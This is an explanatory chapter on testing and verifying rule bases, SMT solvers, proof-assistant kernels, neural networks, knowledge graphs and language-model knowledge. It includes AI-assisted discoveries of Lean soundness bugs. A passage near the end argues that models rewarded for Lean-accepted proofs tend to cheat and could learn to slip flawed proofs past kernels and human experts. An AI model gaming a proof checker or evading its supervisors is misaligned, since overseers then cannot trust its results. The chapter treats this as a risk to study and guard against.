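Simple agreement can also be misleading when most cases are easy. Suppose a panel of pharmacists reviews 1,000 drug orders and thinks 50 need an alert. The system also raises 50 alerts, but only 25 are for the same orders. The two disagree on 50 orders and agree on 950, or 95%, even though the system has missed half the alerts the panel wanted.

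The kappa statistic, which Preece describes as widely used, corrects for agreement by chance. If *p₀* is the observed rate of agreement and *p꜀* the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

Here the system and the panel each call for an alert on 5% of orders. By chance, they would both raise an alert on 0.05 × 0.05 of the orders and both raise none on 0.95 × 0.95, so *p꜀* is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

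Some other tests for agreement are too easy to pass. For numerical answers such as doses, one method calculates the difference between the system's figure and the expert's in each case, and accepts the system if the confidence interval for the average difference includes zero. A system that gave half the patients 100 milligrams too much and the other half 100 milligrams too little would pass, because its errors average out. Using fewer cases also makes the test easier to pass, because it widens the interval. A blinded trial that counts "no detectable difference" as success has a similar weakness, because a handful of cases will seldom reveal a real difference.

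Preece says that early evaluations of both MYCIN and XCON, a system that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, missed flaws that would make them fail in the field. XCON's test cases covered too few of the situations it would have to handle, and MYCIN's developers had not evaluated it in the field. Judges who read MYCIN's advice on paper could assess the choice of antibiotic, but not whether a physician on a busy ward would sit through the consultation to get it.

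## Random testing and AI-led bug searches in solvers and proof checkers

Researchers have few records of real mistakes in rule bases, but they have collected hundreds for SMT solvers. Their main method is fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures.

Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes because the tester lacks an oracle, a way to know the correct answer. A fuzzer can produce a million formulas overnight, but working out which of them are satisfiable is the same problem the solver is built to solve. The worst error is a wrong "unsatisfiable", because for a tool such as Cedar Analysis that answer often means no problem was found.

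In early 2019, few people worried about soundness bugs, which are faults that make a solver return a wrong verdict. Winterer (2024) recalls in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* that the two most popular solvers, Z3 and CVC4, had been in development for over a decade and had shown very few of these bugs.

### Two substitutes for an oracle

One substitute is differential testing, which Cedar's developers also use, but here the tester compares two solvers' answers to the same formula. If they disagree, the tester can often find out which is right by checking whether the values supplied by the solver that answered "satisfiable" make the formula true. This method misses a bug if both solvers make the same mistake, and it can't test a feature that only one of them supports.

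Metamorphic testing needs only one solver. The tester starts from formulas whose answers are already known and changes them in ways that cannot alter the answer. Winterer's version, Semantic Fusion, blends two formulas into one. His example starts with

x > 0 ∧ x > 1

y < 0 ∧ y < 1

Both are satisfiable, for instance with x = 2 and y = −1. Joining them with "and" gives a longer satisfiable formula, but an easy one, because its halves have no variable in common. The method therefore introduces a new variable, z = x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x, so the fuzzer can replace some of the x's and y's at random:

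(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

The old values still satisfy the formula. With z = 1, its four parts become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1. A solver that reports this formula as unsatisfiable therefore has a soundness bug, and the tester knows this without running another solver.

Replacing a variable in an unsatisfiable formula can make it satisfiable. For example, no number satisfies x > 1 ∧ x < 0, but replacing the second x with z − y gives x > 1 ∧ z − y < 0, which is true when x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0. Adding the equation z = x + y restores the contradiction.

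### Five years of testing Z3 and cvc5

Semantic Fusion found 39 soundness bugs, most of them in Z3's handling of strings and nonlinear arithmetic. A simpler method later found 1,254 bugs, 312 of which affected soundness. It takes an existing formula and swaps one operator for another that accepts the same types of input, such as "<" for "≥". The swap can change the correct answer, so the tester has to compare the answers of two solvers.

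Winterer gives these totals for the whole campaign, from July 2019 to July 2024. The solver cvc5 is the successor to CVC4.

| | Z3 | CVC4 and cvc5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 1,273 | 552 | 1,825 |
| Bugs fixed | 928 | 405 | 1,333 |
| Soundness bugs reported | 395 | 88 | 483 |
| Soundness bugs fixed | 275 | 74 | 349 |

The totals refute the old belief that the solvers had almost no such faults. They do not indicate how often a solver gives a wrong answer in practice, because fuzzers do not draw formulas from real use. They also do not show that cvc5 is four times as sound as Z3, because the counts also depend on how many features each solver has and how hard the testers worked on each. Some of the bugs require unusual settings, but 286 of the soundness bugs appeared in the solvers' default modes.

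### Better solvers or exhausted methods

A fuzzer that stops finding bugs may have run out of bugs, or only out of the kind it can find. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, offer evidence for both. Instead of generating formulas at random, their tool, ET, lists them in order of size, starting with the smallest. It found that cvc5 called this formula unsatisfiable, where *a* is a whole number:

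tan(sin(sin(a))) > a

For a = −1, the left side is about −0.923, which is greater than −1. No user, unit test or earlier fuzzing campaign had found this bug. ET found 102 bugs in all, of which the developers confirmed 84. Winterer and Su judged that the benefits of other fuzzers seemed to have levelled off by then. Since ET still found bugs, at least some of that levelling off came from the other fuzzers' methods.

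Winterer and Su also ran 61 releases of the two solvers, spanning six years, on the same eight million formulas. The number of formulas that triggered a bug fell for both solvers. For strings, long considered one of the least stable areas, it fell to zero. Because the method stayed the same across releases, the fall is good evidence that the solvers improved. A solver could also reduce its count by giving up more often, but when allowed eight seconds per formula, Z3 solved about as many as before. The size of the fall is less informative than its direction, because one bug can affect thousands of similar formulas. The test also covered only small formulas, with at most two variables and a single assertion.

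ET's formulas covered eight standard kinds of data, and solvers keep adding others. Engineers at TBTL hit a fault in one of these while testing their own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. As TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains, they reduced the failure to a single equation:

2w + v = 4

The obvious solution is *w* = 2 and *v* = 0, which holds even though the numbers wrap around at a very large prime. The solver treated the left side as a two-digit binary number with digits *w* and *v*. Such a number cannot exceed 3, so the solver answered "unsatisfiable". It had not checked whether *w* and *v* had to be 0 or 1, and nothing in the formula required that. The code already included this check, but a few lines too late. The fix, which cvc5's developers accepted in February 2026, moved six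 lines. Until then, a verifier that relied on this part of cvc5 could have reported that a flawed program was safe.

*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) targets these newer features with a fuzzer. Writing a grammar for each feature by hand is slow, partly because the documentation is often informal. Language models can read the documentation, but about half of the formulas they write directly are invalid, and calling a model for every test is expensive. Once4All uses a model only during preparation, to turn the documentation into a grammar and then write a program that generates pieces of formulas. The solvers try to parse 20 sample pieces, and the model uses their error messages to correct the program, for up to ten rounds. The fuzzer then cuts pieces out of existing formulas, replaces them with generated ones and compares the solvers' results.

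This produced 45 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. One bug, in cvc5's operations on sequences, appeared only if the formula also contained a "there exists" quantifier that barely affected its meaning. The quantifier made the solver run different code, and a person writing tests by hand would have little reason to include it.

A more recent project runs a fuzzer continuously, concentrating on newly changed code. In 90 days it found 42 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 12 of them affecting soundness, and developers confirmed and fixed 33. The older parts of these solvers have therefore probably become much more reliable, but new code still introduces faults, including serious ones.

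### Proofs of False

Proof assistants include a statement called False, and a correct kernel should never accept a proof of it. Testing for this kind of error avoids the oracle problem, since a single accepted proof of False exposes a bug. It is also the worst kind of error, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Random symbols have almost no chance of forming such a proof, so someone has to suspect a missing check in the kernel and build a proof that exploits it. AI models became good at this in 2026.

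In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts had given the model uneven tips, so these counts are not a fair comparison of the two systems. The model's failure to find a bug in Lean was also weak evidence that Lean had none. In July, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week.

Both bugs involved metaprograms, programs inside a Lean file that run while Lean reads the file and can construct definitions and proofs. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers (2026) considered it minor, because a malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. To defend against dishonest proofs, they recommend a tool called comparator, which runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the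 finished proof as plain data, and checks that data separately against a trusted statement of the theorem. Comparator stopped the first bug but not the second.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

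The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list of numbers. The type of the elements is a parameter, since a list could also hold names. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees.

Lean's kernel processes a nested definition by replacing the inner part with a simpler auxiliary type and checking that type. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that if none of the inner type's values used one of its parameters, the parameter disappeared in the replacement, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of False. The bug did no harm in ordinary use because the front end, which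 translates users' source code for the kernel, checks the same position and reports an error. However, a metaprogram can skip the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel.

The main independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, but because of a different bug. A report on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was therefore correct that nanoda had accepted the disproof, and Lean's developers were also correct when they stated in their release notes that nanoda did not have the Lean bug. Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored, but the old version lacked a check on a type's name, and the disproof filled that parameter with exactly the kind of bad expression that the old version let through. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so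 an up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof.

De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the timing was due to the recent arrival of models strong enough to find such bugs.

If the two checkers had failed at random and independently, a single false proof would rarely have passed both. But an attacker can look for a fault in each and build one proof that exploits both. That takes more effort than attacking a single kernel, so a second checker still helps. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped in this case because its treatment of inductive types was translated from the official kernel's, which copied the bug too.

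### Several kernels or a smaller one

In June, Lean's developers had already argued in a presentation that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura drew the same lesson from the July disproof, which needed two distinct bugs to get through. Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can check in separate processes. He rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever produced them.

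In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't start either. He favours a 1970s design in which only a small, protected module can create theorems. The rest of the program has to call that module to apply a rule of logic, so it doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards.

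Paulson's other argument is that Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, whereas Isabelle's developers construct them outside the kernel from a few simpler principles. A mistake in that construction makes a proof fail, but a mistake in a built-in feature can produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that the construction is tedious and that he does not know exactly why systems like Lean cannot do the same.

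The Collatz bug supports him on this second point, since it was in just the kind of feature he would move out of the kernel. A small kernel is not a guarantee, though. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone who cares about soundness above all. (Kumar is a co-author of Candle. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the disproof to help launch a company that relies on it.)

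Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had some examples, though they came from a deliberate search for kernel bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. Lean's developers classed three of the six resulting fixes as repairs of soundness problems, one of which could have let a false proof past comparator. These examples show that nanoda would have stopped attacks that the official kernel allowed. But Paulson was writing about errors in practice, and nobody had yet named a false theorem that people believed until a second checker rejected it.

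The two sides have since moved closer together. Breitner has started building a tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, so that a verified kernel for a simpler logic can check them. Arthur Adjedj, another contributor to Lean, is working on simpler kernels.

### Faults outside the kernel

In September, Lean's developers released a version that fixed three more soundness issues, all found through adversarial testing with AI. According to Openwall, de Moura had said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening". Security specialists have started to treat these faults like any other vulnerability, and VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the severity of the Collatz bug at 6.8 out of 10.

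Even a correct kernel can't catch errors in steps it doesn't check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. The two methods gave different results for one operation on text. For a one-character slice at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire text. A user could therefore prove both that the slice was empty and that it was not, and from that contradiction derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

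When a user asks Lean which assumptions the theorem depends on, the list includes an extra one, which warns that the proof relies on the compiler being correct. But the editor displayed the same blue tick as for a sound proof. The Lean team fixed the dangerous part within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

### Verified kernels and a public test suite

By mid-October, Lean came with four extra kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Claude proved that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

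This rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz one, which no amount of testing can rule out. It doesn't slow checking either. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in roughly 100 seconds.

The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked its proof. A fault in the kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if this particular proof happened to trigger it. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

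Lean4lean also has a verification project, which had not reached inductive types by July. De Moura believes that completing the project would have exposed the Collatz bug, because the proof for inductive types could not have succeeded.

The largest formal proofs are the hardest for people to read, and their size is also making them hard to recheck. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another project has over 50 million. De Moura says the current method of exporting a whole project to an external kernel cannot work at that scale.

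Anyone who writes a new kernel can submit it to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite. It scores each checker on completeness, the share of valid proofs it accepts, and soundness, the share of invalid proofs it rejects. Both scores are needed because a checker that rejected everything would have perfect soundness. The suite now includes a test for the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* puts a malformed expression in the neglected position, and a correct checker has to reject it.

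Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental checker of that name accepted 100 of the 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones, yet its developers say it is not for production use. The rejections show that the checker resists 49 known attacks, but these are not a random sample of possible attacks, so the formula for clean test runs does not apply.

For some tests, nobody is sure of the right answer. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains an odd inductive definition that resembles the Collatz case but is not known to lead to a contradiction. The maintainers have not settled whether a checker should accept it, so they allow either result and leave it out of both scores. Testers need no oracle to know that a checker should reject a proof of False, but they do need one to judge definitions like this. The only complete oracle would be an agreed mathematical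 description of what Lean permits.

### Proofs that every kernel accepts

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn by their authors because they contained a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is real evidence that a paper is correct, despite the summer's bugs, but doesn't guarantee it. If an AI wrote the code, someone has to run further tests before relying on it. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

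*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, that the proof will pass comparator, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

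Max's main reason is that AI companies train models by rewarding them when Lean accepts their proofs. Models trained this way tend to find ways to cheat, and one that learned to get past both the kernel and its human supervisors would be dangerous well beyond mathematics. Thomas also expects attempts at cheating, but thinks experts will catch them quickly. An attack on the kernel must still work after being exported as plain data, which specialists can then examine safely from many angles. For example, writing the bad Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas's argument is convincing for a short proof, but he himself worries about a small trick hidden in an enormous one, since models can now write a hundred million lines.

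The bet also covers a subtler failure, in which the proof is valid but the theorem does not mean what its author says it means. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately constructs an example. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. The paper's version in effect requires the sum minus the target to be zero, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet this requirement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards.

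In December, all six kernel checks on comparator's public website correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true. A seventh kernel would accept it too. Testing the statement on actual numbers reveals the trick immediately, because 3 + 3 gives the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even targets that Karazoupis checked.

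## Measuring and proving properties of learned knowledge

A proof requires a statement to prove, and usually nobody has written one for knowledge learned from data. Suppose the hospital replaces its drug-alert rules with a model that learns from past orders, each labelled by whether a pharmacist stopped it. The labels give the right answer for those orders, but the hospital has no written account of what the model should do with any other order.

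Reading a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does not show what the model has learned. A value of −0.37, for example, means nothing on its own because its effect depends on all the other parameters.

The training data also don't determine what the model does with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the data pair the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the outputs 1, 0 and 1. The formulas |x| and x² both fit, but for an input of 3, |x| gives 3 and x² gives 9. The same problem can arise when a model is used at another hospital, with new drugs and different patients.

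How much a reviewer can see depends on the form of the knowledge. A knowledge graph, one common form, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "amoxicillin, is a, penicillin".

| Form | What a reviewer can inspect | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules or decision tree | Every condition and conclusion | Whether a rule reflects medicine or a quirk of the data |
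| Knowledge graph | Each fact, one at a time | Which facts are missing, and which of millions are wrong |
| Small neural network | The inputs, the outputs and the arithmetic between them | What most individual parameters stand for |
| Language model | Its answers, and some patterns inside the network | Any full list of what it has learned |

The anomaly checkers that researchers built for hand-written rules work just as well on learned ones. The other forms need different methods.

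### Proving a bound on a tiny network

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for inputs *x* between −1 and 1, and try to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes a range for each part separately. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove the property because the method does not account for both parts depending on the same *x*, which means they cannot both be large.

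Splitting the problem on the sign of *x* recovers that fact. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and *y* is again at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

The best current tools often avoid splitting by bounding each ReLU with lines instead of ranges. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, the *x*'s cancel and leave 1, so one calculation proves the property.

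In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the tool has to split the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *n* of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, like SAT.

Their proof turns a SAT formula into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause q₁ ∨ q₂ ∨ q₃ becomes

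1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these values for *n* clauses can output *n* only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. (The full proof adds a few ReLUs to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every SAT problem. As with SAT, this concerns the worst case.

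### Collision advice for drones

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

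Each network takes five measurements as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. It has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so an input that produces a bad instruction can lie between any two that testers try.

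Katz and colleagues built an SMT solver, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. It treats each ReLU's input and output as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours, and an attempt to prove another timed out.

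For two of the failures, the solver found only a mismatch, and people had to decide whether to change the property or the network. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the property was wrong. The other failure was an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

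Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates, so Katz and colleagues did not guarantee that their implementation was sound. Even a sound proof of all ten properties would not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

### The 2026 competition

The same 45 networks are now a test in an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

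Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property. The tool must either report that the property holds for every input in the range or supply a counterexample. Eleven teams entered the competition, up from the eight recorded a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

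The winner's results varied widely between types of problem:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is suitable in a given situation | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label stays the same for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when some pixels change | 18 of 18 |
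| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when all pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same when all pixels change slightly | 36 of 45 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The overall figure of 94% is also a poor predictor of results on a new network, because it depends on which problems people submitted. The transformer problems, for instance, exclude any that a basic method could already prove.

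Most of the image properties concern robustness, because nobody can define "stop sign" as a formula over pixels. Instead, a person labels one photograph, and a tool checks that nearly identical images get the same label. The proof covers only a tiny region around that photograph, so it does not extend to a new photograph of the same sign in the rain.

The sentence classifiers come closest to verifying language. One decides whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To set up a problem, the designers rewrite a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and ask whether every point in the box gets the right label. The property failed in 662 of the 1,080 cases. A misclassified point may not correspond to any sentence, so this result does not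 show that 662 sentences fool the classifier. Even when the property holds, a rewording the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. The proof takes the language model's numbers as given, so it does not verify the language model.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

The judges penalised eight of the thirteen tools for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, on SoundnessBench. Its own team had submitted that benchmark, a set of problems with well-hidden counterexamples, to catch unsound verifiers.

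The true number of wrong answers may be higher, because the right answer is usually unknown and the judges accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, runs the network on many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and can answer "holds" if those stay within the limits. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The judges credited it with 204 of them and penalised it only twice, so an unproven answer can score as well as a proof.

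On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "holds" for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN settled only 123. ACT may be right, but it received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition, and a wrong "holds" was unlikely to be caught here because the designers had already removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples.

Certificates like those for SAT solvers would remove much of this doubt. Researchers have begun to produce them for neural networks, and the organisers want to require them eventually.

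Rounding causes a further problem. Many verifiers treat networks as if they calculated with exact numbers, but real networks round at every step, and different software rounds differently. A property proved with exact arithmetic could therefore still fail, very narrowly, on the computer that runs the network. The organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of a standard program to account for this. If the output broke the property by any margin, the counterexample counted as valid. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool still got full points, but the result could not overturn another tool's "holds".

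### Estimating the accuracy of a knowledge graph

Nobody can prove from the symbols alone that the facts in a knowledge graph are true, so people check a sample. Suppose a hospital's knowledge graph contains a million facts that software extracted from medical articles. Pharmacists check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find 270 correct. The estimated accuracy is 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is

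1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, giving a range of 86.6% to 93.4%. The margin would be practically the same for a billion facts, because it depends on the size of the sample.

This formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable for very accurate graphs. If all 300 sampled facts were correct, it would give 100% with a margin of zero, as if the pharmacists had checked the entire graph. If 29 out of 30 were correct, the range would extend to 103%. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello therefore used the Wilson interval instead. When all 300 facts are correct, it runs from 98.7% to 100%.

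Both are confidence intervals, which people often misread. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. It does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which do have that meaning if one accepts the prior, the assumption made about the graph's accuracy before checking any facts. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, 300 correct facts out of 300 give a 95% credible interval of 99.0% to 100%.

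One method calculates intervals from several priors at once and stops checking facts as soon as one interval is narrow enough. This reduced the cost of checking by up to 47% when the required precision was high. However, stopping this way favours whichever prior gives the narrowest interval, so an auditor with only a few checked facts should also look at how much the intervals differ.

### Checking facts in groups

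Much of the work in checking a fact is finding out what it refers to and where to look it up, so checking five facts about one drug takes less work than checking one fact about each of five drugs. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a sampling framework to reduce this human effort, and later researchers adopted a two-stage version of clustered sampling. They first pick subjects at random, with probability proportional to the number of facts about each. They then check a few facts about each chosen subject, calculate the share that are correct, and average those shares.

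The weighting matters because picking drugs with equal probability can bias the accuracy estimate. Suppose one drug has 90 facts, all correct, and another has 10, all wrong, so the true accuracy is 90%. Picking each drug half the time would give an average estimate of 50%, while picking the first drug 90% of the time would give 90%.

Grouping also makes each fact less informative, because errors tend to cluster. If the software confused two drugs with similar names, everything it recorded about one of them may be wrong. In the extreme case, where the five facts about each drug are all correct or all wrong, 300 facts give only as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 to 7.6 points. Clustered sampling saves money only if the cheaper checks outweigh this loss.

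Language models could check facts far more cheaply than pharmacists, but Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that relying on the models' judgments could put estimates of a knowledge graph's accuracy off by up to 45%. They found it safer to have several models vote on each fact, use the votes to group subjects of similar apparent accuracy, and have people check a sample from each group. This reduced costs by 11% to 54% compared with other sampling methods. Bad votes make the groups less useful, so people have to check more facts, but they do not bias the estimate.

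### What an average leaves out

Suppose 1,000 of the million facts state which pairs of drugs are deadly together. A random sample of 300 facts has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If all 1,000 were wrong, the overall accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

The remedy is to sample the dangerous facts separately. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) mentions grouping facts by usefulness, subject area or expected accuracy, and a hospital could also group them by the harm an error would do. By the formula for clean test runs, it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that fewer than one in a thousand facts is wrong, so with only 1,000 deadly pairs, the pharmacists should check them all.

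Accuracy also doesn't measure missing facts, so a graph with no entry for ampicillin can be 100% accurate. The risk of error grows when an inference engine combines facts. If each fact has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, there is only a 59% chance that all five facts behind a conclusion are correct.

### Knowing and guessing

A language model's weights contain no list of facts to sample, so testers have to ask the model questions. A score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, a test designed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, distinguishes wrong answers from admissions of not knowing. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, the first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. A language model generated the questions from academic and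 industry sources.

The test has three metrics. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

An ordinary test would rank two models equal if each answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first model guesses wrongly on the other 50, its net score is 0 and its hallucination rate is 100%. If the second gives 5 wrong answers and declines 45 questions, its net score is 45 and its hallucination rate is 10%.

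Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. By autumn 2026, the best models did far better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

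The two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was roughly 57%, even though it knew the most of any model. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the next lowest, at 8%. A low rate therefore does not indicate broad knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

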